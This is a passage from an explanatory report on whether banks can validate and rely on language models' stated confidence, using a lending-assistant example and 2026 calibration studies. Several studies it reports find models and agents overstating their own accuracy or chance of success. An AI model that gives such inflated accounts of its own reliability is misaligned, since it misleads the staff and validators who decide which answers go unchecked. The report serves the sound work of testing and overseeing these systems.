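ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models. These were GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini and Nano, six Claude models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, and four Gemini models from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro Preview. The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers keep private so that no model can train on them. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter are precise calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest are effectively unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100.

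With four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although Google had released it more recently than most of the others.

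It is partly unfair to fault a model for scoring worse than guessing, because a guesser who is right 25% of the time has less varied results than a model that is right 69% of the time, which lowers the guesser's Brier score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 69.4% of the questions. If it had stated 0.694 every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its Brier score would still have been 0.212, almost the same as its actual 0.213. Compared with stating their own accuracy every time, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, and only Flash-Lite did far worse.

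The results by question type matter more for the argument from generality, because they show that the size of the error depends on both the task and the model. Nearly all the models answered the calculations accurately and with matching confidence. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and word lookup but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, so a bank that tested it only on spatial puzzles would have wrongly expected overconfidence there too. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. The study can't give a bank a correction to apply, because it had only 50 questions of each type and they were written as a stress test.

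*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) covers more varied tasks and older models: Claude Haiku 3, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4; GPT-4o and o3; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; DeepSeek-V3 and R1; and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Across six sets of questions, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. That nine-point gap is a poor guide to any one use, as the results for four of the models on four of the sets show.

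| Confidence minus accuracy, in points | Logic puzzles (LSAT) | True-or-false trivia | Science trivia | Reading passages (SAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +26 | +8 | −5 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | +50 | +8 | −5 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1 | +14 | −2 | −6 |
| GPT-o3 | −15 | −3 | −15 | −22 |

Someone who tested Claude Sonnet 4 only on reading passages would conclude that its confidence estimates were too low. On the logic puzzles, its average confidence was 71%, but it was right only 45% of the time. The logic set had only 86 usable questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but a difference of 26 or 50 points is too large for that.

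Sonnet 4's gap between confidence and accuracy was even larger when the researchers supplied an answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked how confident it was. About 52% of these answers were correct, but the model's average confidence was 96%. So a bank that had validated the model's confidence in its own lookups would have no good reason to trust the model to check answers from elsewhere.

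### The hard-easy effect

Much of this variation follows the difficulty of the questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

Comparing logic puzzles with reading passages can't isolate difficulty, because the subject changes too. Michael and colleagues therefore built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It predicts the age at death and gives the probability that this prediction is within a certain number of years of the actual age. The researchers calculate the true probability from US Social Security life tables by adding up the chances of death at each age in the range. They can make the question easier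 by widening the range.

When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest version to the easiest, while confidence rose by only 46.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better. Their average confidence on LifeEval was 53.5%, against a true probability of 54.2%, while the other models' average confidence was 66.5%, against a true probability of 52.8%. Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. The researchers used another language model to check for this, and it found strong signs of memorisation in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies but almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Claude Sonnet 3.7's calibration error was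 still only about 0.04, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

The hard-easy effect supports the critics of validation less than it appears to. If errors in confidence follow difficulty, they are partly predictable, and a bank that moves an assistant to harder questions should expect overconfidence. But the bank needs to know how hard the new questions are for the model, which may have little to do with how hard they are for people. The only reliable way to find out is to mark some of the model's answers, and that is most of the work of a new validation.

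### Results on newer models

Providers have replaced many of the models in the older studies, so the problems those studies found may not persist. Overall calibration seems to have improved for the best models, but it still varies a great deal between tasks.

Three studies measured the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 0.096 on ConfidenceBench and 0.025 on the questions in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026). On logic problems in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), it was 0.341 when the model gave its confidence before solving the problem and 0.472 when it did so afterwards. GPT-5.4 had a similar error on logic, 0.483 before solving, and both models did better on trivia. The studies' different prompts may account for some of the spread, but a bank's prompt will differ from all of them.

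The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are similar. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions they had to answer from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions, but became mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence. Buried evidence is a relevant case for a bank whose policy manual runs to hundreds of pages. In that condition, the models from six labs gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them with a stated confidence of 80% or more.

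Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a version of the same model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate of its chance of settling one was 0.617, but the actual rate was 0.103. This 51-point gap probably overstates the general problem, because the model chose only conjectures it rated at 50% or higher, and selecting high estimates tends to select overestimates. However, a lending assistant that releases only answers above a confidence threshold makes the same kind of selection.

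Calibration can also change when a model moves from text to images. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares eight models on two academic benchmarks, the text-based MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best-calibrated model on the text questions, but on MMMU-Pro its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the largest gap for any model was 59.6 points.

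A validator could easily forget that the user's language is also part of the use. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages they studied, on every measure of confidence they used. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities on one set of questions in African languages. The two methods had about the same error in English, so a method chosen for one language may not be the right choice for another.

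Discrimination can fail as well. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports on a task in which six frontier models judged an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The task is unusual, though, and few banks would want a model to do it.

### Whether a correction carries over

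The evidence so far is about the model's raw confidence estimates. A bank can fit a correction to marked answers, or a provider can train the model to give better estimates, and these improvements might carry over even when raw calibration doesn't.

Several results suggest that training a model to state its confidence can improve its estimates in subjects the training did not cover. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained only on mathematics to state its confidence. Its calibration on factual questions improved significantly and was comparable to that of much larger models, even though it answered very few of them correctly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training improved both calibration and discrimination in subjects outside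 the training data. The improvement carried over less well from one kind of confidence task to another, unless the researchers trained the model on several kinds together.

Other attempts were less successful. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a small predictor on a model's internal signals and then moved it between factual recall, logic and mathematics. The gains were inconsistent, and they claimed transfer only within one domain. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a correction fitted to one set of questions cut the calibration error on others by 13.88 points on average, but the benefit shrank as the sets became less alike.

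*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. The researchers fitted a correction on each of three datasets and tested it on the other two. It helped in every case, and sometimes worked better than a correction fitted on the test dataset itself. They attribute this to a strong and consistent bias in the source dataset, provided that both datasets are miscalibrated in the same direction.

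That condition fails if the bank fits the lending assistant's correction only to calculations and then applies it to lookups. The correction would lower 0.90 to 0.66, and because lookups are 96% right, the gap there would grow from 6 points to 30. The hard-easy effect makes it likely that a correction will worsen calibration in this way whenever a bank moves between hard and easy work. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports a mild version. Corrections fitted to school mathematics problems improved calibration on a harder version of the set, while corrections fitted to the harder version generally made it worse on the original.

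Calibration does sometimes carry over from one task to another, but a bank can't know beforehand whether it will in its own case. That uncertainty is enough for the argument from generality to show that a good result on one task is weak evidence about a very different task. The argument doesn't rule out testing the second task as well.

### Tasks with many steps

The problem is worse for agents, whose tasks can take many steps. Suppose the bank extends its assistant to process a whole application in 20 steps, such as reading the payslips, calculating income and checking each policy rule. If every step is right with probability 0.98, the steps are independent, and one error spoils the result, the chance of success is

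$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

A confidence of 0.98 at each step would clear the bank's 0.90 threshold every time, yet a third of the applications would contain an error. To be 90% sure of the whole task, the bank would need about 99.5% at each step. If the true figure is 0.95 at each step instead of 0.98, the chance of completing the task without error falls from about 0.67 to 0.36, so a calibration error of three points per step becomes 31 points for the task.

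Independence is a strong assumption, and real errors may cluster. If all the errors fall in the same few applications, the chance of success could be as high as 0.98. If no two errors fall in the same application, it is 1 − 20 × 0.02, or 0.60. The bank can't determine from the step figures alone where in that range the true chance lies. An agent may also notice and repair a mistake, so one wrong step doesn't necessarily ruin the task.

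Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, argue that calibration methods built for single answers can't deal with errors that compound in this way. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds that a long task often has many valid routes, so nobody can say whether a single step was "correct". The paper instead defines the target as the probability that the whole task succeeds, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. This seems the better target for a bank too, because the bank can check a finished application against its policy.

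Agents are not yet good at estimating their chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks had an average confidence of 77%, although only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, still far too high.

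The direction of the error varies between newer models. *AgentTime* (2026) compares agents' estimates of their own scores on programming tasks with their official scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, and sometimes predicted a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated, typically by more than 10 points. A bank that switched from one of these models to another could therefore need the opposite correction.

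Testing whole tasks takes many runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that the same agent often finishes a long task in one run but not in another, and that a reliable comparison needs about five runs of each configuration. Each run also gives the bank less data, since a 20-step application produces only one outcome, compared with 20 from separate questions.

### Validating one application

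The main reply to the argument from generality is that a bank can validate a single application with a fixed purpose and approved prompts, as Sharma of Citi proposes. For the lending assistant, the bank might define the intended use as branch staff looking up the current lending policy in English, with one model version and one prompt. The definition would explicitly exclude calculations, borrower grades and questions about other products.

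Most of the evidence above supports this reply. If calibration depends on the task, the language, the prompt and the model, then a bank that fixes those things removes much of the variation. It can also fit a correction to the kind of question its system will answer. *Confidence Comes from Experience* includes several such corrections. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, fitting a logistic curve to labelled answers cut the calibration error from 0.076 to 0.040 and barely changed AUROC, which fell from 0.809 to 0.807. Another method, which sorts answers into bins and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, cut the error to 0.004 but reduced AUROC to 0.575, not far above chance.

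The bank still can't rely on someone else's validation. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised domains and that its results apply only to the model versions recorded in the study. A provider's published calibration results deserve the same caution, since they describe a use other than the bank's.

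This approach makes the assistant less useful. In the test of 1,000 questions, restricting the software to lookups would raise the accuracy of released answers from 90% to 96%. The 200 calculations would go to the credit policy team, who would catch 68 errors but also redo 132 answers that were already right. If the bank later wanted the assistant to handle calculations, it would need a new set of marked answers for them. Approved prompts also make the assistant less useful. A loan officer who can choose only from a menu of tested questions in effect has a searchable manual, but the bank bought a language model largely so that staff could ask about the case in front of them.

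If the bank allows free text, users will go beyond the approved use without meaning to. "Can I count the rent, and does that bring her under the debt limit?" requires both a lookup and a calculation. An officer may paste in a tenancy agreement in Spanish, or treat an answer about policy as an opinion on the borrower. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework includes the concern that AI's complexity, opacity and speed may make it harder to "prevent use outside approved boundaries". Written instructions to staff probably won't be enough, so the software needs a way to detect questions it shouldn't answer.

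This filter doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it sends every lookup to the assistant and blocks three calculations in four. In the original mix, the software would release 850 answers, of which 94% would be right. At an even mix, it would release answers to 500 lookups and 125 calculations, and 90% of those would be right, compared with 81% without the filter. The bank would also have to test the filter on questions as staff type them, because the tidy examples in a test set are the easiest to sort.

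A general office assistant such as Copilot has no defined limit on its use, which is a largely sound argument against any single figure for how reliable its confidence is. The bank can still let staff use such a tool for drafts and summaries that they check themselves. But the bank has no basis for letting the tool's stated confidence decide which answers go unchecked, except in uses where it has marked enough answers to know how often those given, say, 0.90 confidence are correct.

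## Conceptual soundness when the workings cannot be seen

A bank can check only a limited number of its assistant's answers, and loan officers will keep asking questions that differ from those it has checked. For a probability-of-default model, the bank can also review the model's conceptual soundness. If the design, assumptions and data make sense, the model has a fair chance of working on borrowers unlike those in the tests. A language model's confidence estimate is much harder to review in this way, because nobody can fully explain how the model produces it.

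### What a validator asks about a default model

In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies count the main modelling choices, the assumptions, any qualitative judgements and the selection of data as part of a model's design. The validator also looks at how the developers built and tested the model.

Suppose a PD model uses an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, missed payments in the past year and time in the current job. The validator asks why each of these should affect default, and whether the bank has the information when it makes the loan. The number of calls from the collections team would predict default very well, but those calls begin only after the borrower has trouble repaying.

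The formula also contains assumptions. If it multiplies the odds of default by 1.35 for every ten-point rise in the debt ratio, then going from 20% to 30% raises the odds by the same proportion as going from 50% to 60%, which may not be true. The data have gaps too, because the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, and those records may all come from years without a recession. The developers might test the formula on loans they set aside and on loans from a later period, and compare it with other formulas.

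The bank can use this review to judge cases outside the tests. If no borrower in the tests had a debt ratio above 45% and an applicant has a ratio of 60%, the validator has good reason to expect a higher PD. She may also make an informed guess that the formula underestimates it, since a household that spends so much on debt has little left for emergencies.

The same questions apply to the lending assistant's confidence estimate:

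| | PD model | Confidence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Why should the debt ratio affect default? | Which parts of the question, the documents and the prompt change the number? |
| Assumptions | Does risk rise with debt as the formula assumes? | Why should a high number go with a correct answer? |
| Data | Do past loans resemble future ones? | Did anyone train the model to state its confidence, and on what questions? |
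| Developers' tests | Does it work on later loans, and better than other formulas? | Does it work on new questions, and better than other ways of getting a number? |

Each way of getting the confidence estimate rests on different assumptions. Repeated sampling assumes that a model without the right answer will give various wrong ones. This is plausible when the model is guessing a date, but less so when it misreads an ambiguous clause in the lending policy, since it may misread the clause the same way every time. Using token probabilities assumes that likely text is usually true. Any reason to trust the confidence a model states has to come from its training.

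### Unexplained and undisclosed workings

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists two obstacles that people often treat as one. Language models' outputs are hard to explain because the models have billions of parameters and take free text as input. Vendors also share few details of how they developed the models.

A model's workings may be kept secret or may be poorly understood, and either problem can occur without the other. Anyone can download an open language model and inspect every parameter, yet be unable to explain why it gave a confidence of 0.9. A credit bureau's score may come from a simple formula that its developers fully understand but keep secret. Disclosure would solve the bank's problem with the credit score, but only part of its problem with the language model.

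Providers have recently begun to disclose less about token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they don't supply token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but a bank that turned reasoning off to get the probabilities would probably get worse answers.

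Google offered token probabilities for its Gemini models and later withdrew them. When Google introduced them on its Vertex AI service, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". A developer, J_Kvt, later complained in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that newer models had stopped returning them, and was told that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* listed token probabilities among the options, but a later version leaves them out. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns them.

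Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, mainly so that developers can try its models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for token probabilities through this interface as "Ignored". So as of early December 2026, a bank that wants the strongest models from these companies should generally expect to work without token probabilities. It can still get them by running an open model on its own machines.

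Dong's claim was too strong even when Google supplied token probabilities, because they show how much more likely the model was to produce one word than another, but not why. A bank that loses access to them loses a useful input to a confidence estimate, but not an explanation of how the model works, since they never provided one.

### The argument from opacity

These obstacles lead to a second argument against relying on a language model's confidence:

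1. To trust an estimate beyond the conditions it was tested in, a bank has to know why the estimate works.
2. Nobody knows this for a language model's confidence.
3. So trust in the confidence estimate ends where testing ends.

This conclusion is milder than the claim that nobody can validate a foundation model, because the bank can still rely on the model where it has tested it. But if that covers only the exact questions in the test, the bank can rely on the model for almost nothing, since loan officers rarely repeat a question word for word. The dispute is therefore about how far test results apply to other questions.

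One reply is that supervisors don't insist on theory, since the 2026 guidance also accepts interpretability measures and comparisons with other models. A bank can use a neural network to grade borrowers even if nobody can write down a theory of the network, and the bank can take the same approach with a language model.

To interpret a PD model, a bank might raise an applicant's debt ratio and check that the PD rises too. It could similarly test its assistant by deleting the clause on rental income from the policy documents and asking the rental question again. The assistant can now only guess, so its confidence should fall. If it still states 0.95, the number evidently does not depend on whether the documents contain the answer. This test needs no access to the model's internals, and a bad result would be reason to distrust the score even on questions the bank hasn't marked. A good result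 would be weaker evidence, because the assistant's confidence could still stay high when it misreads a clause.

Comparing the confidence estimate with a simpler method can also show whether it is useful. In the earlier test of 1,000 questions, the assistant's accuracy was 0.96 on lookups and 0.66 on calculations. Using those two figures as the confidence for every question of each type would have given an AUROC of about 0.77. If the assistant's stated confidence had a lower AUROC, the bank could separate right from wrong answers better by looking only at the type of question.

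The other reply is that banks already rely on vendor models whose code they can't see. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but says the principles of model risk management "remain applicable". The agencies still call it sound practice to understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. They also suggest monitoring the model, comparing its outputs with outcomes, and justifying any changes the bank makes to suit its own business. For the assistant, those changes would include the prompt and the 0.90 threshold.

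This reply works well when a vendor hasn't disclosed how its model works, but much less well when the vendor can't explain it either. The credit bureau's developers can say which payment records raise a score and why, and a bank can press them for documents even if it never sees the formula. A language model's provider could describe its training in full and still not know why the model gives a confidence of 0.9 for one question and 0.7 for another. The bank is also a small customer with little influence over what the provider discloses.

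The first premise is still too strong. A bank can trust a model on next month's applicants without a full explanation of how it works, as long as the bank has a reason to think those applicants resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the model's errors. For a probability-of-default model, economics gives a rough idea of which similarities matter. For a language model's confidence estimate, how far the test results extend depends on what researchers have learned about how the model produces the number.

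### The accuracy signal inside a model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at each layer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether activations contain information about accuracy that is missing from the model's stated confidence. They used three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) and four sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness.

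The researchers first asked a model questions without mentioning confidence. They then used regression on its activations to predict how often it would answer each question correctly in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5, one weighted sum of the activations had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. That figure probably overstates the relationship, because they grouped the questions by accuracy, which averages out noise. On test questions, the best regression explained 55% of the variation in accuracy.

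A second regression predicted the model's stated confidence and explained 85% of the variation. If stated confidence relied on the accuracy signal, the two regressions would give similar weights to the same activations. Miao and Ungar compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of weights that point the same way, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the two signals were almost unrelated.

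Miao and Ungar also changed stated confidence directly by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations. Mistral's average confidence on mathematics questions was 65% without the change, and they could raise it to 99% or lower it to 23% on the same questions. A validator would be alarmed if someone could move a PD model's estimate that far without changing any facts about the borrower.

The relationship also depended on how they asked the model for its confidence. They compared the activation patterns associated with high confidence and with high accuracy. When a model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the two patterns had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the patterns pointed in partly opposite directions.

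The lending assistant gives its answer and its confidence in one reply, so the finding is a reason to try asking for them separately. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems in *Beyond Calibration* also support this. But confidence stated before the assistant answers is an estimate of how likely it is to get the question right, and the bank wants to know whether a particular answer is right. If the assistant gets a question right in seven attempts out of ten, a perfect advance estimate is 0.7 every time, so it can't be used to identify the three wrong answers.

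Miao and Ungar trained a regression on marked answers to read an accuracy signal from the models' activations, then adjusted the activations until the stated confidence matched the signal. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. They conclude that the models contain the information needed for good confidence estimates but fail to use it when stating their confidence. A bank can't repeat this adjustment through a provider's interface, because it needs access to the activations. The signal may also mostly measure how hard a question is. Because the regression learned from marked answers, it shows that the information exists in these small models but not how they produce it.

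### How training changes stated confidence

After a model has learned to predict text, its provider usually trains it further to follow instructions and to give replies that people rate highly. Miao and Ungar cite earlier studies in which this stage, known as post-training, pushed stated confidence towards the top of the scale. Their own results fit this pattern. Without any adjustment, the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 stated about 88% confidence on average, while none of the versions without post-training averaged more than 67% on any set of questions. The comparison is loose because the experiment was not designed to make it and the questions may have differed.

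The adjustments Miao and Ungar developed on the original versions also changed confidence in the post-trained ones. Qwen2.5's average confidence could still go from 39% to 99%. Post-training seems to have raised stated confidence without replacing the mechanism behind it.

A provider can instead use post-training to improve the model's confidence estimates, rewarding it when its stated confidence matches the result. This would give a validator the best available reason to expect high confidence to go with correct answers. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows that the reward alone may not be enough. The researchers sampled ten answers per question from three small reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B). Fewer than 5% of the replies gave a confidence below 0.5, and the estimates clustered at a few high values even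 when the answer was wrong.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the squared gap between its confidence and the result. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model learned to state confidence levels closer to its average accuracy without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their explanation is that this kind of training can reinforce only the values that the model already states. When the model chooses among a few confidence values, the push towards value *i* is

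$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where *π_i* is how often the model states that value, *u_i* is the average reward for stating it, and *J* is the average reward over all the values. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on some question and always states either 0.95 or 0.40. The average reward for confidence is −0.54 for 0.95 and −0.24 for 0.40, so training should favour 0.40. If the model already states 0.40 half the time, the push towards it is 0.076. If it states 0.40 only 1% of the time, the push is 0.003, about 25 times weaker.

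The trained model's confidence changed little with difficulty. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

To fix this, the researchers showed the model a wide range of confidence values before they applied the reward. For each question, they set a target halfway between the model's success rate over 50 attempts and the result of the answer being scored. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the average across all its answers is still 0.6. They also drew equal numbers of training examples at each target value. This approach improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 sets of questions and five training methods.

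This research weakens the second premise without refuting it. Researchers can now give several reasons why a model's stated confidence can be inaccurate, and can describe training that should make it more accurate. But most of these results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a bank usually doesn't know whether its provider trained a much larger model this way.

So the argument's conclusion is roughly right for the stated confidence of a provider's model. A bank can reasonably extend its test results to new questions of the same type, asked in the same way about the same documents. It has little basis for extending them further, because it can't predict even the direction of the error, which the validator could do for the applicant with a 60% debt ratio.

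### What a bank can still review

The Wells Fargo framework shows how much of a conceptual review is still possible when a model's workings are hidden. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who work at Wells Fargo but write in their own name, follow the structure of the 2011 guidance and propose six reviews for conceptual soundness and five for outcomes analysis.

In the first of the six, the bank reads the research on the language model and justifies choosing it. For the lending assistant, that research would include studies of how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to check the data that went into a foundation model, so the bank checks the data it controls. For example, it checks whether its test questions represent what staff ask and whether the people who mark the answers agree with one another.

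A third review covers the model's specification, including the prompt and the settings that control how it picks tokens. The bank might have to explain why it asks the model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and why it asks for that number in the same reply as the answer. The rest of the conceptual review covers explainability, fairness to different groups, and benchmarking, in which the bank has to show that a simpler method wouldn't be enough. For instance, software that finds and displays the relevant policy paragraph might serve the loan officer as well as a generated answer, without the risk of a made-up rule.

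Explainability is the weakest part. Common tools can estimate how much each input contributed to an output, but they need a lot of computation and often treat each word as a separate input, so a validator learns little about the meaning of a paragraph. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think it may be possible to trace each fact in an answer back to a source document. They call explaining the model's general behaviour "a significantly harder problem" and suggest studying how it behaves on carefully chosen test cases, which in practice substitutes tests for an explanation.

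The five reviews for outcomes analysis cover performance and reproducibility, robustness to small input changes, groups of cases where the model does badly, false statements, and offensive language. To find false statements, the bank can sample the model repeatedly and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning sign. It can also have a model write questions to check the facts in an answer, or have another model look for contradictions with the source documents. Each method produces a score, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues insist that people check a sample to see how often the score is wrong.

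They recommend that the bank record every setting needed to reproduce an output. This is hard with a provider's model. When GPT-6 models use reasoning, OpenAI no longer lets developers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the seed, a number that can make random choices repeatable. If a bank can't reproduce an answer, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest measuring how much the meaning varies between repeated answers to the same question.

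The framework gives a validator many checks that don't require seeing inside the model, and most of them are good practice for any application. But none of its eleven reviews is about a confidence estimate, so a bank could complete all six conceptual reviews without learning why it should treat its assistant's confidence of 0.9 as meaningful. The paper also reports no results from using the reviews.

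### Testing with repeated and reworded questions

A bank can also study a hidden model by asking it the same question many times in different words. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, describe a way to do this using only the model's replies. They work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa but, like the Wells Fargo authors, write in their own names.

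The tester fixes the task, model, prompt and settings, then runs the task many times, each in a fresh session so that earlier replies don't affect later ones. The tester groups replies that mean the same thing and calculates the share of replies in each group. These shares are the response distribution. The tester then changes the prompt, for example by rewording the question or adding a fact about the user, and repeats the process.

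To compare two distributions, Garcia-Lorite and Merino use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares. If *p_i* and *q_i* are the shares of reply *i* before and after the change, and there are *K* different replies, then

$$D_{\text{TV}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no reply in common. Suppose one wording produces "medium" 95 times out of 100 and "high" 5 times, while another produces "medium" 70 times and "high" 30 times. The distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, so a quarter of one wording's replies would have to change for the two distributions to match.

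In their banking experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino described a borrower with an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. Under the rules in the prompt, a debt ratio below 30% with no missed payments is low risk, a ratio between 30% and 50% is medium, and a ratio above 50% is high. His ratio is 40%, so he is medium risk. They put the question to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in five wordings, at three temperatures, with 100 runs each.

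How often the model classified him as high risk depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. Asking it to review the debt ratio or clarifying the instructions didn't solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse. The facts and rules were the same in every prompt, so a validator who tested only one wording could have judged the model much too favorably or much too harshly.

Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might classify this borrower correctly every time. The test is still a good argument for the benchmarking review in the Wells Fargo framework, because a spreadsheet formula would apply the same rules without error.

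Part of the result depended on what the testers counted as the answer. One wording asked for the classification on the first line and an explanation below. In some replies, the model wrote "High risk", worked out the 40% ratio and then corrected itself to medium. These replies were wrong if the testers counted only the first line, but this wording was right 100% of the time if they counted the whole reply. Software that reads only the first line would pass on the wrong class, so a bank should mark answers the way its software reads them.

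Grouping matters even more for a confidence estimate that comes from repeated sampling. In another experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked the same model to name the best music album. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that the user loved music and asked for a reason in exactly 20 words. The 50 replies had 45 different wordings but named only two albums, and 94% named *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Comparing exact wordings would have shown almost no agreement, while comparing albums would have given a confidence estimate of 0.94.

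The album experiment also shows how easily a fact about the user can change the reply. At the lowest temperature, adding "I am American" moved the distribution by 0.54 and put *Abbey Road* first. "I am a female" moved it by 0.10, or five replies in 50. This may be harmless for music, but if an applicant's sex changed a risk grade or the confidence attached to it, the bank could have a discrimination problem.

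The placement of information also affected the model's answers. The model still occasionally recommended *The Dark Side of the Moon* at higher temperatures when a separate message said the user disliked the album, but it never did so in 300 runs when the same statement appeared in the question itself or in an uploaded file. A bank that moves its lending policy from the prompt to an attached file should therefore repeat its tests, even if the wording stays the same.

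The method suits a bank that can't see inside its provider's model, and the bank can save the distributions for comparison after an update. But each new wording needs another set of paid runs, and a reply the model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 independent runs. Garcia-Lorite and Merino accept that no one can test every way of asking a question.

A more basic limit is that the model can give the same wrong answer every time. If it called the medium-risk borrower "high" in all 100 runs under all five wordings, every distance between wordings would be zero. The bank can also measure the distance from the correct answer, represented as a distribution with the whole share on "medium". In the example with 70 medium and 30 high replies, that distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30, which is the error rate. Someone has to know that the borrower is medium risk to calculate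 it.

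## Checking confidence against outcomes

Repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, so a bank also needs outcomes analysis. Here, that means comparing the model's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Supervisors have used outcomes analysis on trading losses and loan defaults for decades, and two of their tests are exact enough for a bank to copy.

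### The Basel traffic-light test

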